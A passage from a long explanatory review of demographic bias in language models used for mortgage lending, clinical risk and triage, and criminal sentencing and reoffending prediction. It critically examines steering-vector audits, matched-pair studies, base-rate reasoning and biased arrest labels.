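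Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model approves a mortgage application with a margin of 2.0, and each unit of steering lowers the margin by 0.06. Changing the applicant's name lowers the margin to 1.94, and the model still approves the mortgage. Steering at a strength of 40 lowers it to −0.4, and the model refuses. The same slight dependence on race reverses the decision under strong steering but has almost no effect when only the name changes, although it could still change the decision for an applicant very close to the cut-off.

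Two further checks in the paper are less conclusive than they seem. The first is a placebo test, in which the researchers calculated μ from pairs of names belonging to the same racial group. Steering with these vectors reversed far fewer decisions, which suggests that the original effect depends on race and not just on changing a name. But the placebo vectors were much shorter, so they change the activation less at the same steering strength. Scaling them to the original vector's length would make the comparison fairer.

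The second check took μ from layers near the end of the model and added it at layer 24. The vector from layer 46 reversed all 32 approvals at a strength of only 10. Tripathy and Buckmann conclude that the late layers contain an amplified racial signal rather than noise. But the vector from layer 46 is much longer than the one from layer 24, so it would need less strength to have the same effect even if both carried the same information.

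The steering experiments therefore show that Gemma represents something related to race and that magnifying it can change a lending decision, but not that it changes decisions on ordinary applications. The more serious worry is that an ordinary application could contain a stronger racial signal than a name in a six-line prompt. In hiring, Karvonen and Marks found gaps only after they added realistic details about the company. Nobody has run the equivalent test on these mortgage applications by adding full addresses, employers and supporting letters.

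### Steering within the model's own range

Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2026), in *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors*, dealt with the problem of strength by fitting the steering to the range of activations the model produces for ordinary text. To find a gender direction, they used sentences containing gender stereotypes and measured how strongly the model associated each one with men or women. They then changed each activation to

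new h = h − (the part of h along the gender direction) + λ × v

The subtraction moves every applicant to a neutral point. The vector v follows the gender direction, scaled so that λ = −1 corresponds to a strongly masculine text and λ = +1 to a strongly feminine one. The researchers varied λ in steps of 0.2, fitted a straight line to the model's answers, and used the slope as their measure of bias.

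They applied the method to invented decisions about credit, criminal trials, university admissions and medical exam questions. For the credit task, the researchers added a gender to 1,000 profiles from the corrected edition of German Credit. Changing the stated gender from male to female lowered Llama-3.1-8B's average probability of calling an applicant a bad risk by only 0.69 percentage points. The slope from steering was −5.11 points, which also favours women.

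Cyberey and colleagues then tested whether ordinary inputs could have as large an effect as steering. They removed the stated gender and added first names, using US records of how many girls and boys received each name. The table gives the percentage-point change in the probability of a "bad" rating, so negative figures favour women.

| Model | Stated gender | Names, at least 90% one sex | Names, most extreme only | Steering |
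|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.69 | −1.26 | −4.26 | −5.11 |
| Ministral-8B | −1.16 | −1.02 | −2.94 | −2.36 |
| Fin-Llama3-8B | 1.10 | −0.44 | −1.84 | −3.66 |

The table omits Qwen2.5-7B because the paper gives two different sets of figures for it. Fin-Llama3, a version of Llama adapted to finance, appears to penalise women slightly when the record states their gender and to favour them when a name implies it. Steering correctly predicted the direction of the names' effect, but the test with stated gender did not.

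This is better evidence than reversals at a strength of 40, because real names had about as large an effect as the steering in two of the three models. But the large effects depend on names that belong almost exclusively to one sex. When the researchers included every name that is at least 90% male or female, Llama's figure shrank from −4.26 to −1.26. Most people have names of that kind, so the smaller figure is probably closer to what a lender would see. Nearly exclusive names may also differ from other names in age or ethnic association, which could account for part of the larger effect.

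The slope and the name results are also on slightly different scales, because the slope measures the change from neutral to one end of the range, while the name figures compare men with women. Moving from fully masculine to fully feminine would change Llama's rating by about ten points, more than twice the effect of the most extreme names.

In the admissions and medical tasks, most differences were below one point with both methods, so steering doesn't find a large bias in every task. Steering also left the influence of other credit variables, such as credit history, almost unchanged. The estimates can depend on the texts used to find the direction. In the trial task, steering Saul-7B, a legal model, towards the Black end of the race direction raised the conviction rate by 19.7 points with one set of texts and 4.6 with another.

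Cyberey and colleagues tested gender but not race in the credit task, so their results don't show how Gemma's racial signal would affect a normal mortgage application. To find out, a lender could first use their steering method to identify the attributes a model is sensitive to. Steering doesn't measure the harm to applicants, so the lender would then need to test whether those attributes change any decisions when the names, addresses and documents are realistic.

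### Lending law in the United States and the European Union

US fair-lending law has traditionally covered both unequal treatment, which matched pairs can detect, and disparate impact, where a neutral rule has worse effects on one group. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's final rule, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), took effect on July 21, 2026. The bureau no longer reads the Act as allowing disparate-impact claims, according to the law firm Husch Blackwell in *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul*. Two civil-society groups sued over the rule in October, as Rouzer (2026) reports in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*. States can set their own disparate-impact rules, but the Mortgage Bankers Association has sued to block New Jersey's, as Romero (2026) reports in *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new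 disparate-impact rule*. In the European Union, the AI Act classes systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, but an amendment in July 2026 delayed the resulting duties, which now apply from December 2, 2027, according to the Slovenian regulator AKOS.

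## Diagnosis and clinical risk: when demographic information is also medical evidence

A lender should usually ignore an applicant's sex, but a doctor often needs to know it. Breast cancer is far more common in women than in men, heart disease becomes more common with age, and sickle cell disease is more common among people with African ancestry. A medical model that gives a different answer when the patient's sex changes may therefore be right. Any consistent difference in a matched-pair test of loan applications counts against the model, but to judge a medical model, researchers need to know how large the difference should be.

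### Using a base rate and exaggerating it

Suppose 12% of the men and 8% of the women at a clinic have a disease, and a certain symptom is three times as common among people with the disease as among people without it. Bayes' rule gives the risk for a patient who has the symptom:

odds of disease after seeing the symptom = odds before × 3

A man's odds rise from 0.14 (0.12/0.88) to 0.41, which is a probability of 29%. A woman's odds rise from 0.09 (0.08/0.92) to 0.26, or 21%. The table compares three invented models.

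| Model | Assumed rate, men | Assumed rate, women | Estimate for the man | Estimate for the woman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the true rates | 12% | 8% | 29% | 21% |
| Exaggerates the difference | 24% | 4% | 49% | 11% |
| Ignores sex | 10% | 10% | 25% | 25% |

If the clinic scans everyone with a risk above 15%, both patients get a scan under the first and third models. Under the second, only the man does, although the woman's real risk is 21%. The model that ignores sex passes a matched-pair test perfectly, but it underestimates the man's risk and overestimates the woman's.

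Even a correct base rate can mislead if the model counts the same evidence twice. If men have the disease more often only because more of them smoke, and the record already shows that the patient smokes, the patient's sex adds no further information about risk. Recorded rates can also be wrong. If doctors have often missed the disease in women, the true rate among women is above the recorded 8%, and a model that matches the records will underestimate their risk.

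GPT-4 can exaggerate real differences in how common a disease is among racial groups. *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias* (Lee, Shang and colleagues, 2026) reports that when researchers asked GPT-4 to describe a case of sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease, it wrote about a Black patient 97% of the time. Sarcoidosis is more common among Black Americans, but they are only about 13% of the US population, so the disease would have to be more than 200 times as common among them as among everyone else for 97% of patients to be Black. However, describing a typical case is a different task from diagnosing a patient, and a model that does it badly could still diagnose well.

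The same paper shows how researchers often handle this problem. It tests models on emergency triage, where staff rate how urgently each patient needs care, and assumes that the rating should not depend on sex or race. It acknowledges that sex can sometimes justify a different rating, but the American triage guidelines contain no explicit rules for this.

### Gaps in a model trained on hospital notes

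Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2020) ran an early test of clinical language models in *Hurtful Words*. They took SciBERT, a masked language model pretrained on scientific papers, and continued its pretraining on notes from MIMIC-III, a database of intensive-care patients at a Boston hospital. They then froze the model and trained a separate classifier on its embeddings for each of 57 tasks. One task was to predict death in hospital. The other 56 were to identify each of 25 conditions and three broader categories of disease, once from all of a patient's notes and once from the first note alone.

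The table shows how many tasks had a statistically significant gap and, in brackets, the percentage of those gaps in which the named group had the higher rate. Recall is the share of people with a condition whom the classifier identifies, so a recall gap is an equal opportunity gap. Specificity is the share of people without the condition whom it clears.

| Group | Recall | Positive predictions | Specificity |
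|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 13 (62%) | 25 (36%) | 20 (80%) |
| Black patients | 5 (20%) | 18 (72%) | 11 (18%) |
| Hispanic patients | 7 (0%) | 18 (0%) | 20 (100%) |
| Medicare patients | 33 (85%) | 51 (92%) | 48 (6%) |
| Medicaid patients | 20 (20%) | 31 (19%) | 30 (83%) |

The largest number of gaps involved insurance. Medicare mainly covers people aged 65 and over, who have higher rates of most of these conditions. A classifier that predicts disease more often for them will find more of the real cases and also raise more false alarms, which is the pattern in the table. The pattern is reversed for Hispanic patients, who had fewer positive predictions and more missed cases. They may have had lower rates of disease, or doctors may have failed to diagnose them. The study can't distinguish these explanations because its labels come from hospital billing codes.

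Some of the other gaps are weak evidence. Across 57 tasks, about three would show a significant gap by chance, not many fewer than the five recall gaps found for Black patients. For race and insurance, the researchers also compared each group with whichever other group differed from it most, which makes chance findings more likely. But many of the gaps for ethnicity and insurance remained significant after a correction for multiple tests.

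Zhang and colleagues also tried to remove information about sex during pretraining, by penalising the model when a second network could recover it. The number of significant recall gaps between men and women fell from 13 to 9, and the other two counts did not change. A newly trained classifier could still recover a patient's sex from the resulting embeddings.

A fill-in-the-blank test gives clearer evidence of what the model learned from the notes. It measured how much mentioning a condition raised the probability of male and female words. For hypertension, SciBERT's scores were almost equal, at 0.41 for male words and 0.44 for female words. After further pretraining, they were 0.44 and −0.40, so mentioning hypertension multiplied the odds of a male word over a female one by about 2.3. Men were 55.8% of the patients whose notes mentioned hypertension and about 56% of the patients in the main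 prediction tasks, so hypertension was hardly any evidence of a patient's sex in this hospital. The model had learned a much stronger link than the records support. The comparison is rough because the two percentages describe slightly different sets of patients.

These results show intrinsic bias in the model and downstream bias in the classifiers, but not that the first caused the second. Testing this would require training the same classifiers without the pretrained model, as Steed and colleagues did with biographies.

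### Comparing ClinicalBERT with its own training notes

ClinicalBERT is a similar model, made by continuing the pretraining of BERT on MIMIC-III notes. Soetan (2026), in *A Computational Audit of Demographic Association Encoding in ClinicalBERT Language Predictions*, compared its associations directly with those notes. The audit used 98 sentences from the notes, such as one about how a patient reacted when staff tried to move them. Soetan left the key word blank and described the patient as, for example, a white man or a Black woman. For many of the words, the score was:

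score = log P(word | sentence, group) − log P(word | sentence, white man)

A negative score means the model assigns the word a lower probability for that group than for white men. After descriptions of Black men and women, the model gave lower probabilities to "requested", "agreed", "declined" and "agitated". Soetan then counted how often such words appear in notes about each group. "Refused" appears 15.4 times per 10,000 words in notes about Black patients and 7.8 in notes about white patients, yet the model gave it a lower probability for Black women than for white men.

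Of the 32 associations that Soetan counts as significant, 21 (65.6%) ran in the opposite direction to the notes. For Black patients, the figure was 12 of 15 (80%). These contradictions don't necessarily strengthen a stereotype. For example, the model linked the unflattering words "refused" and "agitated" with Black patients less than the notes did. Soetan calls the contradictions bias amplification, but most researchers use that term for a larger disparity in the same direction.

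The figures also warrant some caution because the paper lists only 17 significant results, but its comparison with the notes includes words, such as "cooperative", that are not among them. Of the 16 listed results that can be compared by race, 13 contradict the notes, so this discrepancy doesn't seem to have inflated the headline figure.

More seriously, the word counts appear to come from very small samples. All the published rates for Asian patients are multiples of 4.76 per 10,000, which is what a sample of about 2,100 words would produce. The rates for Black patients fit a sample of about 13,000 words, in which "agitated" would have appeared six times, a rate of 4.6 compared with 4.4 for white patients. One fewer appearance would have reversed the comparison. The same is true of "agreed", and these two words account for four of the nine contradictions that involve Black patients.

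Soetan concludes that the model generated most of the bias, because the notes don't contain it. But BERT had learned from books and encyclopedia articles before it was trained on hospital notes. An association that contradicts the notes could come from that earlier text, which would make it pretrained bias that survived further training. Running the same test on the original BERT would help settle this.

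The audit measures associations in the model's representations through the words the model predicts in sentences about a patient's behaviour. It does not examine diagnoses, treatment or patient outcomes. A classifier built on ClinicalBERT might barely use these associations, just as several models with strong stereotypes about Chilean surnames barely used them when scoring candidates.

### Predicting diabetes from race or sex alone

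In *Early Risk Prediction with Temporally and Contextually Grounded Clinical Language Processing*, Chaturvedi, Zhou and colleagues (2025) used clinical notes written before any diagnosis to predict who would develop type 2 diabetes. They tested their predictions on 712 patients from a private American hospital and 291 from MIMIC-IV, a newer version of the Boston database.

Demographic prior probing tested what a prompted model, Llama 3.1 8B, assumed about each group when given only a patient's race, ethnicity or gender and no medical information. US population data show that diagnosed diabetes is most common among Black adults, followed by Hispanic and Asian adults, and least common among white adults. Men have a higher risk than women.

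The model's answers sometimes matched this order, but they were inconsistent. In one answer diabetes was more common among white people, and in another it was more common among Black and Hispanic people. Its answers about men and women were just as inconsistent. The researchers don't report how often each answer appeared, so the probe shows that the model's assumptions are unstable but doesn't measure how far they are from the true rates.

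They also ran the prompted model on the full notes, with and without the patient's demographic details. The table shows equal opportunity gaps, where a positive figure means the model identified a larger share of future diabetes patients in a group than among everyone else.

| Group | Private hospital, without details | Private hospital, with details | MIMIC-IV, without details | MIMIC-IV, with details |
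|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.03 | 0.13 | −0.23 | −0.03 |
| White | −0.03 | −0.08 | 0.12 | −0.08 |
| Asian | Not reported | Not reported | 0.06 | 0.41 |
| Women | 0.02 | 0.05 | −0.07 | −0.04 |

In MIMIC-IV, the details almost closed a large gap that had disadvantaged Black patients, but at the private hospital they created one in Black patients' favour. The gap of 0.41 for Asian patients may depend on very few people, because Asian patients were the smallest racial group in a small test set.

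Chaturvedi and colleagues report that demographic details slightly improved the language models' accuracy. Differences in diabetes rates between groups are unlikely to explain the improvement, because the researchers had matched patients with and without diabetes by age, sex and race. About half of each demographic group in the test set went on to develop diabetes, so a patient's race alone was not evidence of the outcome. Race may have helped the models interpret something in the notes, or the small improvement may be due to chance.

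Fine-tuning a smaller model, Llama 3.2 1B, with LoRA raised its ROC-AUC from 0.47 to 0.65 at the private hospital and from 0.40 to 0.64 on MIMIC-IV. At the private hospital, the fine-tuned model's equal opportunity gaps were all 0.06 or smaller. On MIMIC-IV, however, the share of patients with future diabetes that it identified was 19 percentage points higher for women than for men, and 32 points lower for Asian patients than for everyone else. A method based on graphs of medical events had an even larger gap of 37 points for Asian patients without using demographic details, so stated race is probably not the main cause. The gap for Asian patients had the opposite sign in the prompted model, but the two models also differ in size, so the change can't be attributed to fine-tuning.

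### Emergency recommendations from prompted models

One of the largest matched-pair audits in medicine began with 500 invented emergency cases. In *Socio-Demographic Biases in Medical Decision-Making by Large Language Models*, Omar, Soffer and colleagues (2024) gave each case to nine prompted models with no demographic label and with each of 23 labels, such as "Black", "unhoused" or "high-income". The expanded study, published in *Nature Medicine* in April 2025, used 1,000 cases in 32 versions and collected more than 1.7 million recommendations, according to Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?*.

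The size of the effect depended heavily on the decision. These are some of the significant differences in the earlier version, relative to the same patient without a label:

| Decision | Label | Model | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health assessment | Unhoused | GPT-4o | 73.3% |
| Mental health assessment | Transgender man | GPT-4o | 40.6% |
| More intensive care, such as admission | Unhoused | Phi-3.5-mini | 13.6% |
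| More advanced tests | High income | Qwen2 72B | 7.4% |
| Urgent triage | Black | Llama 3.1 70B | 2.7% |

Across all nine models combined, labelling a patient Black, unhoused, Native American or transgender raised the triage score by less than 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. The published version of *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* gives a factor of about six to seven for mental health assessments of LGBTQIA+ patients.

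Some of these differences are easier to defend than others. A doctor might reasonably admit an unhoused patient who has nowhere to recover, even if they would send someone else home with the same injury. Homelessness can also be a reason to ask about mental health, although it's hard to see how it would justify a 73% increase across ordinary emergency cases. The income result is smaller than the mental health results, but it is clearer evidence of unfairness because there is no comparable medical reason to give richer patients more scans.

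### How often an answer changes anyway

*Beyond Accuracy* (Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi, 2026) tested six prompted models on 150 questions from a US medical licensing exam. Each model answered the questions first unchanged and then with an opening phrase that described the patient as a Black, white or Hispanic man or woman. The answer changed in 1,097 of 5,400 comparisons (20.3%). The rates reported for individual models ranged from 16.0% for MedGemma 27B to 59.3% for OpenBioLLM 8B. They average 36%, and the paper doesn't explain why that is so much higher than the overall figure.

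The added phrase also made some questions nonsensical. When a question didn't open with the patient's age in the expected form, the program described the patient as 45, so one prompt began with a 45-year-old white man and continued with the original 25-year-old woman. If the answer to such a question changed, the contradiction could be the cause, rather than race or sex.

The researchers also ran the models at a setting that adds randomness to their answers, and didn't report how often an answer changed when they repeated the identical question. Young and Matthews describe earlier work in which six models changed between 2.5% and 23.7% of their clinical decisions when the prompt stayed the same. A rate of 20.3% falls within that range, so it is weak evidence that the demographic details caused the changes.

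Young and Matthews took account of this instability in their own, larger test of pain management. They tested 17 models in 24 configurations, using 50 cases written by clinicians and six of their own. None of the 1,386 comparisons between demographic groups remained significant after correction. In the clinicians' cases, 237 of 238 differences in pain ratings were equivalent to zero within a quarter of a point on a ten-point scale. The choice of model mattered far more. The same white male patient received the higher opioid dose in 6% of responses from one configuration and 93% from another.

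This is consistent with the findings of Omar and colleagues, whose largest effects involved housing, gender identity and sexual orientation. Young and Matthews describe another triage audit with a similar pattern, in which homelessness, psychiatric history and substance use changed a patient's priority in harmful ways but race did not.

### When a model fails one fairness test and passes another

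In *EQUITRIAGE*, Young (2026) tested five prompted models on 18,714 emergency cases based on real records, including pairs that differed only in the patient's sex. Young and Matthews report that swapping the sex changed between 9.9% and 43.8% of the urgency ratings, depending on the model.

One of the models, DeepSeek-V3.1, consistently rated one sex as more urgent in these swaps. Yet it was almost equally well calibrated for both sexes, with a gap of only 0.013, which means that men and women with the same rating had similar chances of later being admitted to hospital.

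A model that uses true base rates would produce the same combination. In the invented clinic, the model with the correct rates gives a man and a woman different estimates for the same symptom, and both are accurate. The small calibration gap is therefore some evidence that the model's use of sex was reasonable. This evidence isn't conclusive, because doctors decide whom to admit, and their decisions may be biased too.

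### A model fine-tuned on real triage decisions

Fine-tuned models have had far less testing of this kind. For *Auditing Sex/Gender Disparities in Emergency Triage with LLM-based Paired Comparisons* (2025), Guerra-Adames, Avalos-Fernandez and colleagues trained Mistral NeMo 12B to predict the urgency ratings nurses had given patients at a hospital in Bordeaux. They then used a second language model to rewrite 72,444 test records with the patient's sex swapped. Two reviewers checked 500 of the rewritten records and found almost all correct.

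The female version of a record was 1.1 percentage points more likely than the male version to receive a less urgent rating (95% confidence interval 0.9 to 1.3). With a model trained and tested on MIMIC-IV, the difference was 2.2 points. The average shift in Bordeaux was about 0.01 on a five-level scale, which the researchers consider unlikely to matter for any individual patient.

Editing the notes affected the ratings much more than the sex described in them did. When the researchers swapped the sex only in the written notes, the ratings became more urgent on balance by 10 to 12 points, whether the change was from man to woman or from woman to man. The main result is based on the difference between the two directions, which largely cancels out the effects of editing.

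Guerra-Adames and colleagues trained the model to imitate the nurses in order to reveal patterns in their decisions. The difference of one or two points could therefore come from the nurses' ratings, from associations Mistral NeMo had learned in pretraining, or from both. Fine-tuning a copy with its pretrained weights reset on the same records would help separate these sources. If that copy rated women as less urgent by the same amount, the nurses' ratings would be the likelier source.

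## Sentencing and reoffending predictions

A court may want a model to predict whether a defendant is likely to reoffend, or to propose a verdict or sentence. Researchers often group both tasks under criminal justice, but models go wrong on them in different ways. A prediction of reoffending can be checked against whether the person reoffended, although the available data record this poorly. A proposed sentence has no correct answer, so researchers can only compare it with the sentence a judge chose or test whether it changes with details that should be irrelevant.

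### What the COMPAS label records

Researchers got Broward County's risk scores from the news organisation ProPublica, which requested them from the sheriff's office and matched them with criminal records. For most of its analysis, ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* defines reoffending as a new arrest within two years, excluding traffic tickets and arrests for missing a court hearing. A defendant who commits a burglary that the police never solve therefore gets the same label as one who commits no crime.

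ProPublica found that, among defendants who were not arrested again, COMPAS had rated 45% of Black defendants and 23% of white defendants as medium or high risk. Critics replied that these ratings predicted re-arrest about equally well for both groups, since 63% of the Black defendants and 59% of the white defendants who received them were arrested again. Both calculations use re-arrest to measure reoffending.

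### Why fine-tuning can't correct the label

Suppose a town has two districts, and 40% of released defendants in each district reoffend. The police patrol North heavily and South lightly.

| | North | South |
|---|---|---|
| Released defendants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Reoffend | 400 | 400 |
| Share of reoffenders the police arrest | 60% | 30% |
| Labelled as reoffenders | 240 | 120 |

A model that fits these labels well predicts an average risk of 24% in North and 12% in South, although the true risk is 40% in both. If most defendants in North are Black and most in South are white, the difference in policing produces a racial gap in predicted risk.

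The weighted average used earlier for loans is a rough model of fine-tuning. Pretraining again has the same weight as 100 labelled examples. One pretrained model starts with no gap between the districts, and another with a gap of 30 percentage points.

| Labelled examples | Gap, unbiased start | Gap, biased start |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 30 |
| 100 | 6.0 | 21.0 |
| 1,000 | 10.9 | 13.6 |
| 10,000 | 11.9 | 12.2 |

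Fine-tuning moves both models toward the 12-point gap in the labels. This removes much of the second model's bias but gives the first model a bias it didn't have. A pretrained model that correctly predicted 40% everywhere would fit the labels worse than one that predicted 24% and 12%, so training would make it less accurate.

Collecting more records doesn't correct this error, because the records would look the same if 24% of defendants in North and 12% in South reoffended and the police caught all of them. Testing against re-arrest labels can't reveal the error either. Liu and colleagues used these labels when they found that fine-tuning narrowed GPT-3.5's racial gap on COMPAS.

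### Past arrests have the same fault

Policing also affects the number of past arrests, which is usually one of the inputs. *The Progression of Disparities within the Criminal Justice System* (2023) estimates the number of crimes by dividing arrests by the arrest rate. In the invented town, someone from North with three past arrests has probably committed about five offences (3 / 0.6), and someone from South with the same number has probably committed about ten (3 / 0.3). A model trained on re-arrest may still rate the person from North as the higher risk, because the police there are more likely to make another arrest.

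Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2023) demonstrated this with simulated data in *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink*. Adding a person's neighbourhood to a model based on past arrests always improved its predictions of new arrests, but it made predictions of actual offending worse when the neighbourhood had little effect on behaviour. They advise leaving such a feature out, which may be harder with a language model because it can infer the neighbourhood from other details in a file.

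Nobody knows how large the fault in COMPAS is, because undetected offences go unrecorded. In *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*, Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova (2020) calculated how different assumptions about these offences would affect COMPAS's error rates. One assumption was that white defendants reoffended as often as Black defendants were re-arrested, which would mean that 12% of white defendants had reoffended without being arrested. The racial gaps in error rates then depended on how many of these hidden reoffenders had high scores. In most of the possible cases, the gaps were larger than ProPublica had measured.

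The label doesn't always exaggerate the risk of Black defendants, and the evidence that it does is strongest for drug crimes. Fogliato and his co-authors cite surveys in which white people were at least as likely as Black people to use or sell drugs, but Black people were more than twice as likely to be arrested for doing so. For violent crime, *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues, 2021) examined about 3.5 million incidents known to the police in 16 US states. Black and white offenders were arrested at similar rates for murder and rape, but white offenders were generally arrested at higher rates for assault and robbery. Much of that difference arose because police forces in areas with a larger share of Black offenders made arrests in a smaller share of cases.

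Counting only violent re-arrests might therefore give a better label. But *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) points out that designers would then have less data to learn from, so they would face the same shortage of labels that lenders do.

Recent work with language models still uses re-arrest to measure reoffending. *AgenticSimLaw* (2026) simulates a debate in a juvenile courtroom to predict whether young offenders will be arrested again within three years. It's unclear how much a language model adds to such predictions. Using data from a randomised trial involving criminal defendants, *Leveraging Large Language Models to Improve Precision in Randomized Controlled Trials* (2026) found that a model's predictions of reoffending added nothing to what the dataset's existing variables explained. Criminal history often predicts reoffending but did not in this trial,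 so the model's general knowledge about crime may have been little help.

### Sentences for 1,100 Chinese cases

In *LLMs on Trial*, Hu, Xue and colleagues (2025) asked language models to sentence defendants in real Chinese criminal cases. They started with 1,100 court documents and varied 65 attributes, producing 177,100 versions of the case facts. Some attributes described the defendant or victim, such as their sex, ethnicity, wealth and sexual orientation. Others described the defence lawyer, prosecutor or judge, or the procedure, such as whether the court broadcast the trial online. The researchers left out cases in which the law makes an attribute relevant, as a defendant's occupation can be in a bribery case.

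Each prompt told the model to act as a judge and give the sentence in months. The researchers tested 16 models released between January 2024 and January 2025, including versions of Gemini, Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek. The main results cover 15 of them, run at a setting that keeps randomness low. There were three measures:

- Inconsistency is the share of cases in which the sentence changes when an attribute changes.
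- Bias is a consistent shift towards longer or shorter sentences. The researchers estimated it with a regression on the logarithm of the sentence, comparing versions of the same case.
- Unequal error, which they call imbalanced inaccuracy, means that the distance between the model's sentence and the judge's real one depends on the attribute.

In the researchers' illustration, judges sentence men and women to 150 months each, while a model predicts 100 months for men and 200 for women. The model is biased, even though its predictions are off by 50 months for both groups.

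Inconsistency ranged from 7.5% for GLM-4 Flash to 59% for LFM 40B. The 15 published figures average about 21%, although the text of the paper says "over 15%". As with the medical exam questions, some of these changes may be unrelated to the attributes.

The evidence of bias is stronger. On average, 26 of the 65 attributes had a statistically significant effect on a model's sentences, and chance would explain only about seven to ten. Fourteen of the 15 models had more significant effects than chance could plausibly produce. Unequal error was significant in 13 models and borderline in another. Demographic attributes had more significant effects than the rest, but one of the most influential attributes was the level of the court. Higher courts usually hear more serious cases, so a model may use the level of the court to estimate how serious the crime was.

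Statistically significant effects were not necessarily large. The table converts some of the published regression results for two related models into percentage changes in sentence length.

| Change to the case | GLM-4 | GLM-4 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Defendant is a woman, not a man | −2.8% | +5.7% |
| Defendant is from an ethnic minority, not Han Chinese | +1.7% | −8.7% |
| Defendant has no savings, not a million yuan | −5.4% | −11.1% |
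| Victim has no savings, not a million yuan | −4.8% | −7.9% |

GLM-4 takes less than two months off a five-year sentence when the defendant is a woman. The two models also differ in whether they lengthen or shorten sentences for women and ethnic minorities, so a court couldn't assume that one model's bias would appear in another.

General inaccuracy was a far bigger problem. The models' sentences differed from the judges' by an average of 65 months. The average percentage error was 219%, which must come largely from sentences that were too long, since a sentence can't be more than 100% too short.

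Hu and colleagues found no significant effect of release date on fairness, but the release dates spanned only about a year, so this is weak evidence about the models of late 2026. They also found that larger models were no less biased. Qwen2.5 had 30 biased attributes in its 72-billion-parameter version and 25 in its 7-billion-parameter version.

More accurate models tended to show bias on more attributes, which the researchers interpret as a side effect of learning from real judicial patterns. Another possible reason is that small effects are easier to detect in a model whose answers vary less. When the researchers increased the randomness of the answers, fewer attributes had significant effects, probably because the noise hid the effects.

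Many of the biases matched those earlier research had found among human judges, such as shorter sentences for women. But some models also responded to sexual orientation, which Chinese court documents rarely mention. Hu and colleagues conclude that the biases don't come only from court records. They only prompted the models, so they couldn't trace any of the biases to a particular stage of training.

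### Dialect and the death penalty

A defendant's dialect can also signal race. *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024; later published in *Nature*) tested whether dialect affects the decisions of 12 versions of older models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4. It adapts the matched-guise experiments of sociolinguistics, in which people hear recordings in two dialects and judge the speakers.

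The researchers used 2,019 tweets in African American English, each with a translation into standard American English. One tweet begins "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream", and its translation begins "I am so happy". They also used unrelated tweets in each dialect, because speakers of different dialects may write about different things. None of the prompts mentioned race.

In the first criminal test, the prompt described a person accused of an unspecified crime, with a tweet as the only evidence. The researchers compared the probabilities the models gave to "convicted" and "acquitted". The models convicted 68.7% of the speakers of African American English and 62.1% of the speakers of standard English. In the second test, the defendant had committed first-degree murder, and the models chose between a life sentence and death. They chose death for 27.7% of the speakers of African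 American English and 22.8% of the speakers of standard English. Further tests suggested that the models were not simply penalising any dialect or any departure from standard English.

Hofmann and colleagues then compared GPT-3 with GPT-3.5, which was also trained on human feedback. They prompted each model either by naming African Americans (overt) or by giving only the dialect (covert). They scored the adjectives each model associated most strongly with the group from −2 (very negative) to 2 (very positive).

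| | GPT-3, no human feedback | GPT-3.5, with human feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Overt | −0.22 | 1.05 |
| Covert | −1.15 | −1.03 |

The overt associations became much more positive, while the small change in the covert ones was not statistically significant. This is good evidence that a model can pass a test that names racial groups and still have strong negative associations with a dialect. It's weaker evidence about human feedback in general, because it comes from a single pair of models.

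*Dialect vs Demographics* describes later research that may help explain the result. African American English makes up between 0.007% and 0.18% of documents in major training datasets. Reward models, which score answers during training on human feedback, also tend to give higher scores to standard English.

The conviction and death-sentence results come from older models, and no published study appears to have repeated those tests on models from 2025 or 2026. Newer studies of dialect test other judgements. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* uses the same paired tweets but has models rate the writer's traits. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026) tested 19 models on labelling texts. Abdullah and Orji (2026), in *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*, found covert bias in judgements related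 to housing and extended the test to two Nigerian varieties of English. Dialect bias therefore persists in models newer than GPT-4, but its current effect on verdicts is unknown.

*When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (Wu, 2026) collected 432,000 decisions from 20 models acting as jurors in controversial American cases. The political ideology assigned to a juror strongly affected the severity of the verdict, and an emotional statement could hurt the defendant. *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (Liu, 2026) gave five models an embezzlement case in which the defendant was either a doctor or a receptionist. DeepSeek V3.1 sentenced the doctor to about a year more than the receptionist. For three other models, the two sentences differed by less than four months, and Claude Sonnet 4 gave no usable answer. The study did not test race or sex.

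### Courts and probation services

Probation officers in England and Wales use an AI tool called Justice Transcribe to take notes at meetings. Scottish Legal News' *England* cites a National Audit Office case study that puts the possible saving at about 450,000 hours of staff time each year. The tool doesn't propose sentences, but an error in its notes could matter if someone later relies on them to assess risk.

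*Responsible AI in criminal justice* (2026) warns of a more direct route, in which a language model fills in an offender's risk assessment form. An inflated rating could then contribute to a decision to imprison the offender. The paper does not report that probation services already use language models this way.

Evidence about courts is harder to find. None of the experiments on verdicts and sentences studied a court that uses a language model for these decisions. The experiments didn't survey judicial practice, so they don't rule out that some courts do.

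Hypothetical verdicts are a poor substitute for evidence from real use. A tweet doesn't show whether someone committed murder, and several experiments in other fields found that models rely more on group signals when they have little other information about a person. The Chinese cases are more realistic because they contain the facts of real crimes, but the model still decides alone. In a real court, lawyers could challenge its proposal and a judge could reject it. The judge might also give it too much weight, particularly if bias changes the sentence by only a few months and the result looks reasonable. To measure the effect on defendants, researchers would need to compare judges' decisions with and without the model's advice.

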